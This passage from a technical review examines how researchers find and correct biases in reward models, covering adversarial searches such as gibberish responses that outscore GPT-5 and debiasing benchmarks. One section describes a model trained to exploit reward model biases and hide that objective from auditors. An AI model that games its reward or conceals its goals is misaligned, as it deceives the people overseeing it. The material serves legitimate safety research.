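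The Auditor may also miss some shared biases. Beigi and colleagues label its training examples using the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one in the reward model's activations. They count a Hacker response as an exploit if it outscores the preferred response but lies in a different direction. If annotators tended to prefer longer responses, that direction will partly represent length, and a padded response will look genuine. The researchers check the preferred responses against task-specific measures of quality, which should help where such measures exist.

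Reasoning tasks offer firmer evidence that a reward model overrates a response, because a reasoning step can be valid or invalid, while tone and style have no equivalent standard. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator changes a correct step in a chain of reasoning into an incorrect one and wins if the reward model still accepts it. Scoring depends on whether the step is actually valid, so the game doesn't require a second reward model.

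### Training on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues turn their attacks into training data without further annotation. Each new pair has an ordinary response with an above-average reward as the preferred response and an adversarial response to the same prompt as the rejected one. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack the new model. After two rounds the attack no longer works, though this is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

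In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models and search engines' ranking models against several families of attack, including token swaps and the insertion of unrelated sentences. Training against one family often gave little protection against another, but training against a combination worked better. They tested 256 candidate edits at each of up to 512 steps per attack, because smaller searches made the models look more robust than they were.

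Adversarial training made RLHF more stable. Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. In the synthetic setting, the best quality that a policy reached rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality no longer fell as training continued. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, rising from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as standard RLHF.

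Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues think this is because the adversarial responses are too similar, which fits the finding that each reward model has one main fault. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore all exploit the same bias. *ARES* (2026) collects more failures, stopping at 4,000 by default. It turns cases where the reward model fails, alone or together with the policy, into preference pairs for fine-tuning.

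### Guiding a response one token at a time

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search without training a policy against the target. Their method, REFORM, steers a language model while it writes. To find bad responses that score too high, they first train a policy $\pi^-$ on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write what annotators rejected. At each position $i$, they take its five most probable next tokens, $V_5$, and choose

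$$y_i=\arg\max_{v\in V_5}\Big[R\big(x,[y_{<i},v]\big)+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,y_{<i})\Big].$$

The first term favours tokens that raise the target's reward, and the second keeps the text fluent. The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its score for a partial one is only approximate. The finished response counts as a failure of the reward model if it outscores the response that annotators preferred. A reverse search starts from a normally trained policy and looks for good responses that score too low.

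Pathmanathan and Huang tested this method on reward models based on Mistral 7B. They used two safety-related datasets, HH-RLHF (42,537 training pairs) and BeaverTails (about 75,000), and sampled 512 test examples from each. They compared the method with random edits and with Jiang and colleagues' search, which uses attributes chosen in advance. They used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that good responses remained good and bad ones remained bad.

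REFORM found good responses that score too low more effectively than either alternative, and it needed no list of attributes. It found bad responses that score too high, which matter more for reward hacking, only about as well as the alternatives did. Considering ten or more tokens at each step uncovered more of these overrated responses but made the text less readable. Each method had one attempt per example because of cost, so more attempts might change the comparison.

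REFORM doesn't need a second reward model, but its evidence of quality comes from the same preference labels that trained the target reward model. If annotators chose padded answers, the reversed policy learns to write concise ones. The search will then tend to avoid padded answers that the target overrates, and may even return concise answers as examples of bad ones.

### Searching beyond plausible text

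Adv-RM and REFORM both start from a language model that writes normal prose, which limits the responses they can search. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) removed this limit by using single-token responses, which are few enough to test exhaustively. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

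The rankings differed widely. Two models from the same developer put "LOVE" and "freedom" near the top, but one ranked mostly slurs and words for violence at the bottom, while the other ranked mostly fragments of computer code there and also gave "homosexuals" one of its lowest scores. To look for errors, Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website whose visitors have made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. "Black people" came about 203rd of roughly 7,500 items in the human ranking but averaged 6,591st across the reward models. The researchers suspect that such terms appear mostly in rejected examples in safety training data.

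Asking for both the greatest and the worst thing helps show whether a reward model penalises a word itself or scores it low because it is an unsuitable answer. When the researchers extended the search to two and three tokens, using gradients to choose replacements, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to both questions, so the reward model seems to penalise the word itself.

These examples concern underrating, but the search also found that models tended to overrate more common words. After controlling for how positive or negative a word is, this held in eight of the ten models when the prompt asked for the worst thing, five when it asked for the greatest and two when it asked for the best.

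The rankings also suggest that reward models share errors, which a search for disagreement between them would miss. On the EloEverything items, the average rank correlation was 0.55 between pairs of reward models but only 0.29 between a reward model and people. The human ranking is an imperfect reference, since the site's visitors were self-selected and saw pictures as well as words.

A one-word answer can't show padding, flattery or misplaced confidence. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched long responses instead, without requiring them to be readable. Their method, TOMPA, has a language model write a response, then replaces each token with another according to a fixed scheme, such as a random shuffle of the vocabulary. The result is gibberish, which people can recognise as a bad answer without a second reward model. The target reward model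 scores it, and reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write text whose scrambled version scores high.

The main target was Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2. On 100 test prompts, GPT-5's answers averaged a reward of 17.5 and random tokens averaged −3.4. After training, responses scrambled by the random shuffle averaged 43.8, and all 800 beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. With the same method, 92.9% of responses beat GPT-5's on the Qwen version of the reward model. Before training, the shuffled responses almost never won, so the search had found particular patterns that the reward model overrates, rather than a general preference for gibberish.

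It is unclear how much these patterns matter for RLHF. Zhang, Huo and colleagues turned off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a policy that writes normal sentences would be unlikely to produce such text. But the result shows that a reward model can get a top benchmark score and still make enormous errors on text unlike the benchmark's.

### From a response to a bias that can be tested

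A single overrated response doesn't establish a bias in Wang and colleagues' sense. Someone still has to identify an attribute that successful attacks share and test it on counterfactual pairs made from ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues use examples to describe the faults they found but do not report such a test.

The test could change the interpretation of Adv-RM's results. For example, a short program could strip the punctuation from ordinary responses without the stray changes that a rewriter makes. If the reward rose, Nemotron 340B would have a bias in the formal sense. If the reward stayed the same, the model would merely fail to penalise missing punctuation, and training would not push a policy towards omitting it. Adv-RM can't distinguish these cases because it requires only that the target model score the response above average while the second model gives it a low score.

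REFORM's examples raise a different problem, which is that the cause of a wrong score can be unclear. In one, a user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, and the response advises against it in erratic capitals, with phrases such as "CybeaR AttaCK". It scores −1.2, while a response that explains how to launch the attack scores 2.1. Pathmanathan and Huang label the example as capitalisation of harmful words, but it also contains misspellings and broken grammar, and any of these could have lowered the reward. They say that the method finds failures but not their causes.

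A language model could do the naming quickly, but it would tend to choose a familiar label and leave out whatever it has no words for, which is the limitation that adversarial search avoids. For example, one group of TOMPA's responses could reasonably be described as "repeated fragments in several languages". The first 1,792 tokens of these responses also fit that description, but on their own they score only about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers. Adding the last 256 tokens raises the score above 30. A test set built from the description would probably miss the fault.

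Researchers can check a named attribute by measuring how much of the original error it reproduces. If an adversarial response scores 2.0 points too high, but adding the attribute to ordinary responses raises their reward by only 0.5, the description has probably missed most of the cause. Researchers can also locate the parts that inflate the score before naming them, by cutting the response down piece by piece and scoring each version, as Zhang, Huo and colleagues did for length.

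## Studies that retrain a model and retest it on found biases

A developer who has confirmed a new bias can train the reward model to stop rewarding it, or keep it out of training and use it to test a debiasing method. The same bias can't serve both purposes for the same model, because a good score might show only that the model learned its training examples. Lai and colleagues and He and colleagues both retrained models on the biases their systems had found, and Lai and colleagues also built a benchmark from found biases. Their studies include most of the parts of a fresh test but combine them differently.

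### From a found bias to a fresh test

The procedure for a fresh test has five steps.

1. The developers finish the debiased reward model and freeze it, including settings such as the strength of a correction.
2. Someone runs a discovery tool and keeps the results from the developers.
3. The testers measure each candidate bias again on prompts that the search did not use, and drop the candidates that fail.
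4. For each remaining bias, they build pairs in which they know which response is better.
5. They score the same pairs with the debiased model (the treated model) and with the model as it was before debiasing (the untreated model).

The models have to be frozen before the search, because any later adjustment could be a response to what the search found. Testing both models on the same pairs prevents a difference in difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of the debiasing.

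For questions about facts, mathematics or code, testers can know which response is better by pairing a correct answer with a wrong one and adding the attribute to the wrong one. Questions of tone or style have no correct answer, so testers need a reference judge to confirm that the attribute makes a response worse or no better.

Accuracy on such pairs also depends on how well a reward model recognises correct answers in general. Testers should therefore score each pair without the attribute, with it in the wrong answer, and with it in the correct answer. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

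| Where the attribute appears | Accuracy, untreated model | Accuracy, treated model |
|---|---|---|
| In neither answer | 80% | 84% |
| In the wrong answer | 60% | 88% |
| In the correct answer | 90% | 72% |

The treated model overcorrects and now penalises the attribute wherever it appears. Adding the attribute to the wrong answer lowers the untreated model's accuracy by 20 points but raises the treated model's by 4. When the correct answer has the attribute, the treated model loses 12 points. A test that left out the last row would not detect this overcorrection.

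### A benchmark made from found biases

Lai and colleagues built JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench, using ten biases that BiasScope had found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They rewrote the wrong answer in each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs ten times, producing 6,200 new pairs. Qwen3-32B then judged every pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and they kept the 1,341 pairs on which it chose the wrong answer both times.

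Four trained reviewers checked these pairs, with at least two judging each pair independently. For code and open-ended questions, they also consulted three strong language models. They removed 163 pairs in which the two answers came to the same result, leaving 1,178. Their agreement was 0.92 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rewritten answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals, so length is much less of a concern here than in BiasScope's experiments on RewardBench.

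| Judge model | Error rate on JudgeBench | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average error rate rises by 25.9 points, from 27.4% to 53.2%. (One passage in the paper gives 25.9% as the error rate itself.) Three of the five models do worse than guessing, so something in these pairs makes them favor the wrong answer.

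It is unclear how much of the rise comes from the ten biases, because the filter also selects hard questions. If Qwen3-32B had failed on 134 of the original questions and the rewriting had changed nothing, the filter would have kept all ten versions of each of those questions, or 1,340 pairs, which is almost exactly the number it did keep. Other models would probably also do badly on questions that Qwen3-32B gets wrong. The rewriting must have had some effect, given how much it raised error rates in the earlier experiments, but the comparison with all 620 original pairs can't separate that effect from the filter's. Scoring the five models on the original versions of the surviving questions would separate them.

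Lai and colleagues say the reviewers verified that bias caused the errors. The review they describe could show that the two answers really differ, but not why a model preferred the wrong one.

JudgeBench-Pro still meets two requirements for a fresh test, because its biases come from an automated search and every pair has an objectively correct answer. It would be a reasonable fresh test for a debiasing method finished before the benchmark came out, provided the method's developers also ran the original versions of the questions.

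### Retraining judges on BiasScope's biases

Lai and colleagues also used the biases BiasScope found for training. They had the teacher model rewrite the rejected answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to exploit the biases found in each judge model. They trained two judge models with DPO on the rewritten data and, for comparison, on the original data. They tested the retrained judges on RewardBench, not on JudgeBench-Pro.

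| Judge model and part of RewardBench | Error before training | After original data | After rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, overall | 14.3% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B, reasoning | 10.9% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B, safety | 13.6% | 22.9% | 20.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, overall | 21.5% | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, reasoning | 22.2% | 21.8% | 18.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, safety | 13.5% | 17.8% | 15.4% |

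Training on the rewritten data clearly works better than training on the original data, but for Mistral-7B most of that advantage comes from avoiding the damage the original data does. Compared with the judges before retraining, the overall error rate falls by only 1.0 and 1.2 points, or about 30 and 36 items out of 2,985, and both judges become worse on safety. Mistral-7B's error rate before training is 14.3% in this experiment but 34.7% on RewardBench in the same paper's length experiment, so details of the set-up, such as the prompt or the choice of items, can affect the error rate far more than the retraining did.

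RewardBench is a weak test of debiasing because BiasScope had searched for the biases on the same items, and the versions used for testing contain no added biases. A lower error rate could come from less reliance on the found biases or from better judgement in general.

### Retraining reward models on RewardExplainer's biases

He et al. trained three reward models against the suspected biases their explainers found. For each bias, they sampled 500 pairs from a public Skywork dataset and had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected response. They kept a pair only if a second GPT-4o call judged that the preferred response was still better and that only the rejected one had the bias. For RM-Mistral-7B, with six suspected biases, 775 of 3,000 pairs passed this check and a length filter. They mixed these pairs with the same number of ordinary ones and fine-tuned the reward model on the result. As a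 control, they fine-tuned another copy on an equal amount of ordinary data.

They tested the models on two benchmarks of reward hacking and bias. RewardHackBench comes from *HARVE* (2026), which reports that eight open reward models remain vulnerable to the benchmark's examples from professional and general settings. JudgeBiasBench comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which defines a taxonomy of biases and adds them to responses in a controlled way. They also used JudgeBench to check general ability.

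| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.22 | 62.59 | 58.57 |
| FsfairX | Ordinary data | 74.77 | 65.13 | 59.43 |
| FsfairX | With found biases | 77.84 | 70.41 | 60.29 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.22 | 69.04 | 63.51 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Ordinary data | 76.22 | 70.10 | 61.60 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | With found biases | 78.70 | 74.54 | 62.18 |
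| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | None | 76.94 | 75.77 | 70.69 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | Ordinary data | 77.56 | 76.36 | 71.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | With found biases | 77.97 | 76.64 | 70.29 |

On RewardHackBench, FsfairX gained 7.6 points, but it gained 4.6 in the control, which used only ordinary data. The found biases therefore added about 3.1 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Skywork. On JudgeBiasBench, they added more for the two older models, 5.3 and 4.4 points, but again almost nothing for Skywork.

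Skywork's scores fell in two of RewardHackBench's five categories, from 79.52 to 77.14 on sycophancy and from 80.31 to 79.79 on style. The published percentages fit a test set of 967 items, with 210 on sycophancy and 193 on style, so the falls amount to five items and one item respectively. Ordinary data lowered Skywork's sycophancy score further, to 76.19, so the found biases are an unlikely cause. Skywork's overall advantage over the control is also small, at 0.4 points, or four items. He and colleagues repeated the explainer's training with different random seeds but report only one result for each debiased reward model, so differences this small are weak evidence.

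The category scores may also show what the models learned from the found biases. Training on ordinary data lowered the sycophancy score of all three reward models. Training with the found biases raised the scores of FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B above their original level, and both beat the control by 6.2 points. It never beat the control on style, although two of the biases found in RM-Mistral-7B, verbosity padding and prestige wording, are largely matters of style.

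This experiment trains on found biases and tests on named categories, which is the reverse of a fresh test. It is useful for showing whether training against the output of an automated search also reduces familiar kinds of reward hacking, but it can't show whether the treatment helps with a bias that nobody had listed when He and colleagues designed it. The named categories also overlap with the training. JudgeBiasBench covers length, assertiveness and sycophancy, among others, and the explainer's training data included known length and sycophancy hacks. *HARVE* and RewardExplainer share two authors, so the designers of the treatment knew RewardHackBench's categories.

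He and colleagues could turn their experiment into a fresh test. They already have the treated models and the controls, so they would only need to run a new search on these models and score all of them on the biases it finds.

### Correcting named attributes, one dataset at a time

*BiasReducer* uses neither of these designs. It corrects seven attributes named in advance (length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy) and tests the corrected models on benchmarks for the same kinds of bias. Its method of choosing corrections also conflicts with freezing the model before a test.

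The method applies to reward models whose last step is linear, so that the reward is $w^{\top}h+b$ for an internal representation $h$ of the response. For each attribute $a$, it estimates the direction $C_a$ in which $h$ tends to change when the attribute becomes stronger, and replaces the weights $w$ with

$$w_a(\lambda)=w-\lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C_a}{C_a^{\top}C_a}\,C_a.$$

At $\lambda=1$, the reward no longer varies, on average, with the method's measure of the attribute. Below 1, some of the dependence remains, and above 1, it changes sign. The method uses the $\lambda$ that changes rewards the most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

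The method then uses the benchmark's responses, but not its preference labels, to rank the attributes by how strongly the original reward depends on them and by how much each correction would change the scores. It combines up to four corrections. Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench.

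The scores don't describe one finished reward model, because the method chooses new corrections for each of the seven JudgeBiasBench subsets it uses. Each subset covers one kind of bias. The labels stay hidden, but a subset full of flattering responses can still reveal that flattery is being tested. The paper's own comparison suggests that choosing corrections separately for each subset matters. With a single correction, choosing one for each subset raised accuracy on JudgeBiasBench by 6.0 points, while choosing one beforehand on the source data and using it everywhere raised accuracy by only 1.0 point. On RM-Bench-Hard, the correction chosen beforehand did slightly better, with a gain of 6.6 points compared with 6.2. In a fresh test, the developers would have to choose the corrections before anyone built the test pairs.

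Two of the benchmarks also reward overcorrection. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting, so a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. RM-Bench-Hard also uses only pairs in which the better response has the plainer style. A single correction at $\lambda=1$ raised RM-Mistral-7B's Arena-StyleConflict score by 21.5 points. The strength that the method chose raised it by 31.4 points, which suggests a value above 1. Neither benchmark contains pairs that would show whether the edited model now underrates good long answers.

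For each of five style biases, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred response has more of the attribute and pairs where it has less. On pairs where the preferred response had fewer paragraph breaks, FsfairX's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 74.9% and another reward model's from 90.7% to 89.6%, although paragraph breaks were one of the method's targets. The test covers only the five biases the method was built around, and its designers tuned it on 500 other items from the same benchmark.

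### Why a found bias looks weaker the second time

The remaining difficulties come from the test's design and would arise even with a perfect rewriter and judge. The numbers in the calculations here and below are invented for illustration.

A search keeps the attributes with the largest measured effects, and some of these owe their place partly to luck. Suppose that the true strengths of all candidate attributes vary around zero with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.3, and that the error in one measurement has a standard deviation $\sigma$ that is also 0.3. If both follow bell curves, an attribute measured at $m$ has an expected true strength of

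$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid m]=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,m.$$

With these values, the fraction is one half. A bias measured at 0.8 has an expected true strength of 0.4, and measuring the same model again without retraining it should give about 0.4. A developer who compared the retrained model's new result with the original model's result from the search could therefore report that debiasing had halved the bias when it had no effect.

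The remedy is to discard the search's measurements and score both models on new pairs. Using larger samples in the search also helps. If the error of 0.3 came from 16 independent pairs, 200 pairs would reduce it to about 0.085, and a bias measured at 0.8 would have an expected true strength of 0.74. But searches use small samples to save money, so the first measurement of a bias is usually among the least reliable.

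### Which model to search

New pairs remove the luck in the measurements, but choosing the biases from only one model still distorts the comparison. A search of the untreated model can't find a bias that debiasing created, such as the stronger preference for lists that Zhang and colleagues measured in Park and colleagues' model. A search of the treated model can find new biases and surviving old ones, but it misses those that debiasing removed, so it gives no comparable baseline for the untreated model.

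The distortion can be large. Imagine a treatment that has no benefit overall and merely shuffles the reward model's biases, weakening some and strengthening others. A search finds five biases in the untreated model and five different ones in the treated model, and new pairs give these average strengths:

| Biases found by searching | Strength in the untreated model | Strength in the treated model |
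|---|---|---|
| The untreated model | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The treated model | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Either model (all ten) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A study would report that the treatment had halved the model's biases if it searched only the untreated model, or doubled them if it searched only the treated one. Because only the combined list gives the right answer, testers should search both models, merge duplicates, and score both models on every bias that either search found.

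The searches of the untreated and treated models need the same tool, prompts and budget. The number of biases a search finds isn't a good measure by itself, since BiasScope's counts changed a great deal with the choice of teacher model. For RewardExplainer, an equal search would also require training a new explainer on the treated model, because an explainer trained on the untreated model has learned what that model rewards.

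Results from He and colleagues add a third model to the comparison, a copy retrained on ordinary data. Without it, testers could credit the debiasing method with improvements that any extra training would bring. The testers should search this copy for biases too. Otherwise it would be tested only on biases found in other models and would look better than it is.

### How many biases a test needs

Suppose the searches produce ten biases and the testers build 200 pairs for each. These 2,000 pairs contain much less information than 2,000 unrelated ones, because results on pairs for the same bias tend to improve or fail to improve together. For example, a treatment that teaches a reward model to ignore uncited quotations will help on most of the 200 pairs that contain them.

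With $k$ biases, $m$ pairs for each and a correlation $\rho$ between the results of two pairs for the same bias, the equivalent number of independent pairs is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For $k=10$, $m=200$ and $\rho=0.2$, the denominator is 40.8, so the 2,000 pairs give about as much information as 49 independent pairs. If a model is right on about half of the pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is about 7 points, compared with about 1 point for 2,000 independent pairs. Most of the improvements in the studies above are smaller than 7 points. Comparing two models on the same pairs is usually more precise than either score alone, but the differences between the models are subject to the same loss of information.

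Adding more pairs for the same biases barely helps, because $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ approaches $k/\rho$ as $m$ grows, and that limit is 50 in this example. Adding biases helps much more, since forty biases with 50 pairs each also make 2,000 pairs but are equivalent to about 185 independent ones.

This calculation assumes that the ten biases represent the wider set that the search could have found. If the testers only want to know whether the treatment reduced these particular ten, the number of pairs for each matters much more. But in a fresh test, it is usually more important to know whether the treatment reduces biases across the wider set. Wang and colleagues' search confirmed ten biases in one reward model, so a single search may well supply too few. Some of the ten may also overlap. For instance, uncited quotations and invented details could be two descriptions of the same underlying fault.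 JudgeBench-Pro has the same limitation, since its 1,178 pairs come from ten biases and reuse the same questions.

Naturally occurring pairs can be even scarcer. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, every model and method has an accuracy of either 66.67% or 100% on pairs where the preferred response has less bold text, which would be consistent with a subset of three pairs. Edited pairs avoid this problem because testers can make as many as they need.

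### When a test set stops being fresh

A test set is fresh only until its results influence the reward model. If developers learn that the treated model still rewards uncited quotations, they can add training pairs that penalise such quotations. The next version will do better on the same test, but because rewarding uncited quotations is now a known bias, the score measures only whether the targeted correction worked.

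This can happen even if nobody trains on the test pairs or reads them. If the developers compare 20 equally good versions of a debiasing method, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. If the developers choose that version and report its score, they will claim an improvement that doesn't exist. Choosing a correction strength such as $\lambda$ by its test score has the same effect.

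Publishing the biases can gradually make a benchmark less useful as a fresh test. Once a paper lists the ten biases behind a benchmark, later developers can design around them, deliberately or not, and their training data may include examples. The benchmark can still help check whether a known bias has come back.

BiasScope's and RewardExplainer's cycle of searching and retraining is a sensible way to improve a reward model, but the biases used for training in each round can no longer serve as fresh tests. Developers could set aside some of the biases from each search for later tests. They would have to divide the list by bias, because training on half of the pairs for a bias means the other half no longer tests the model on something new. Each test would then cover fewer biases and be less precise. The biases set aside would also come from a search of an earlier version of the model, so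 they could not include any that the latest round of training had created, and the final model would still need its own search.

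## What discovery tools miss, and when a debiasing method misses the same things

A fresh test can include only the biases that a discovery tool finds, so a debiased reward model can pass it and still have most of its faults, especially if the debiasing method and the tool miss the same ones. Nobody has a full list of an ordinary reward model's biases, so researchers can count the missed ones only in a model whose biases they already know, usually because they put them there.

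### Searching for planted biases

Wang and colleagues planted biases in an ordinary reward model towards three kinds of response: those that open with a filler such as "Sure" or "Certainly", those with section headings, and those with lists. A short program detects each attribute, so no language model has to decide whether a response has it. The same reward model served as both the target and the reference judge. If a response had the attribute, they added a fixed bonus to the target's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects a reward. They then checked whether the proposer named the planted attribute.

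The proposer still named the filler openings when the noise was much larger than the bonus. If the scores carried almost no information about the openings, the proposer must have named them largely for other reasons. Wang and colleagues infer that the proposer doesn't only propose attributes that separate high scorers from low ones. Chatbots often open with "Certainly!", and a language model may mention it whenever it appears. Running the proposer with no planted bias would show how often this happens.

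Detection depended heavily on how common the attribute was in the sampled responses. It was best when a good share of them had the attribute and a good share lacked it, and it fell when the attribute was rare or nearly universal. A rough calculation shows why. If the proposer sees six responses to a prompt, it sees responses both with and without the attribute 97% of the time when half of all responses have it, but only 26% of the time when 5% or 95% do.

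Each condition had only ten trials, so the detection rates are imprecise. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between 24% and 76%, and ten in ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

The test also leaves out several ways of missing a bias. It covers only the proposing step, although a later filter or a poor rewriter can lose a bias that the proposer named. The judge is set up to disfavor the planted attribute, so the test can't show what happens when the judge shares the reward model's preference. People had also already studied all three attributes. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases, which is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence about rare or unfamiliar ones.

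The strangest find, triple spacing, suggests that discovery depends a lot on luck. One sampled response happened to contain a typo, and the proposer listed minor spelling errors as a candidate. Over the next three rounds, a language model changed this to repeated words, then extra spacing, then triple spaces. The first two versions lowered the reward, by 0.40 and 0.76, and were probably kept only because the judge so strongly preferred responses without them. Without the typo, or with a stricter filter, the search would probably have missed triple spacing.

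### Auditing a model trained to exploit biases

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a larger exercise with a known answer. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit a documented list of reward model biases and hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

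They first trained Llama on synthetic documents describing 52 reward model biases, such as preferences for responses that recommend films, give country populations in parentheses or add unnecessary decimal places. The model then wrote several responses to each prompt, and a classifier counted how many of the relevant biases each response exploited. DPO training made the high-scoring responses more likely. A final round of DPO taught the model not to reveal its objective when questioned.

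After this training, an automated questioner almost never got the model to reveal its objective, even when the questioner already had the list of biases. This alone is weak evidence, because the same questioning procedure had produced the training examples for concealment. The researchers therefore tried two techniques they had not trained against: having the model write the user's next message, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour. In the original study, these revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively. In the replication, both rates were close to zero over 100 samples each. With so few samples, only the fall from 11.4% is large enough to detect.

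Examining the model's internals was more productive. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on the original Llama model, and looked at the 20 features with the highest total activation at the start of the assistant's turn. One feature was active where the model quoted populations, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, and also on the documents that described the biases. In the original Llama, this feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms and discussions of machine learning, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective. The researchers also knew which habits to look for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

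These audits examine a policy, not a reward model. The score in the replication came from a classifier that counted listed biases, so there was no biased reward model to search. The failed techniques also tried to make the model disclose its objective, but the concealment training hadn't reduced how often it exploited the biases, so its habits were still visible in its responses. An auditor who read many responses might have noticed the films and the decimal places even if the model never disclosed its objective. The design would still transfer well to reward models. Someone could train one to favour a secret list of 50 attributes and count how many each discovery tool recovers.

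### How misses come to be shared

Using the same language model for several jobs is a common cause of shared misses. In the search by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 mini both edits responses and checks the edits. They expect the choice of reference judge to matter little as long as it is capable and well aligned. That is plausible for obvious faults such as triple spaces, but it is less safe to assume for faults that language models rate highly, such as a fluent explanation with a subtle error. If the judge prefers the flawed version, the search treats the attribute as a legitimate preference and discards it.

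Human labels don't fully solve this. He and colleagues use human preferences to pick out suspected biases but rely on GPT-5.5 for the final decision. They also exclude pairs that people rated as ties, so they would tend to miss a reward for something people neither like nor dislike.

Debiasing methods and discovery tools can also both draw on published research. Some debiasing methods target biases from earlier papers, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* does, and a discovery tool's language model was probably trained on the same papers. Wang and colleagues hide the purpose of the search from their proposer so that it is less likely to repeat descriptions of known biases from its training data. The replicated audit shows that language models can use such descriptions. Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of the DPO training, yet that training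 also made the model exploit those five more often, although it had only been trained on descriptions of them.

The debiasing method and the discovery tool can also miss the same bias because they sample the same kinds of prompts. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on 512 varied prompts and found that their target reward model favoured only one of them, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, the model also strongly favoured lists. If a method's training data and a tool's prompts both contain few how-to requests, neither is likely to pick up the preference for lists.

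Finally, the same attack can supply both the training data and the test. Adv-RM's attack, for example, stopped working on reward models retrained on the examples it had found. Any faults the attack misses are then missing from both the training data and the test.

### A debiasing method that names qualities instead of biases

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid depending on a list of biases. Their method, Crome, assumes that a response's true quality depends on a few attributes, such as factuality and relevance, while the features that merely accompany quality are numerous and mostly unknown. Under this assumption, a developer who can list the quality attributes doesn't need to identify the biases.

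Gemini 2.0 Flash names five qualities. For responses in UltraFeedback, it writes new versions that are better or worse in one quality at a time. These pairs teach the reward model what to reward. To teach it what to ignore, the researchers take two existing answers, attach them to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss for such a neutral pair is

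$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The training loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Suppose a question about volcanoes is paired with two answers about tax returns, one long and full of headings, the other short and plain. Neither answers the question, so training pushes their rewards together without anyone having to name length or headings as biases.

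Neutral pairs can therefore cover biases that nobody has noticed, as long as the biasing feature appears in the data and differs between the two answers. Triple spacing would be covered only if some answers contained it. Sycophancy is harder to cover, because an answer that agrees with the user's view on taxes no longer does so when it is paired with a question about volcanoes. The reward model could also learn a shortcut, giving all irrelevant answers similar scores while still favouring longer answers among the relevant ones. But adding neutral pairs improved accuracy on two benchmarks, so the reward model probably learned more than this shortcut.

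Gemini's stylistic habits can bias the other pairs. If it adds headings whenever it makes an answer clearer, headings will appear in the winning answers, and only the neutral pairs counteract this. The researchers prove that the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes, which is why a method might cope with thousands of unnamed ones. But the proof assumes that each edit changes exactly one quality and nothing else that depends on it, and a consistent habit such as adding headings would break this assumption.

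The evaluations come from several sources:

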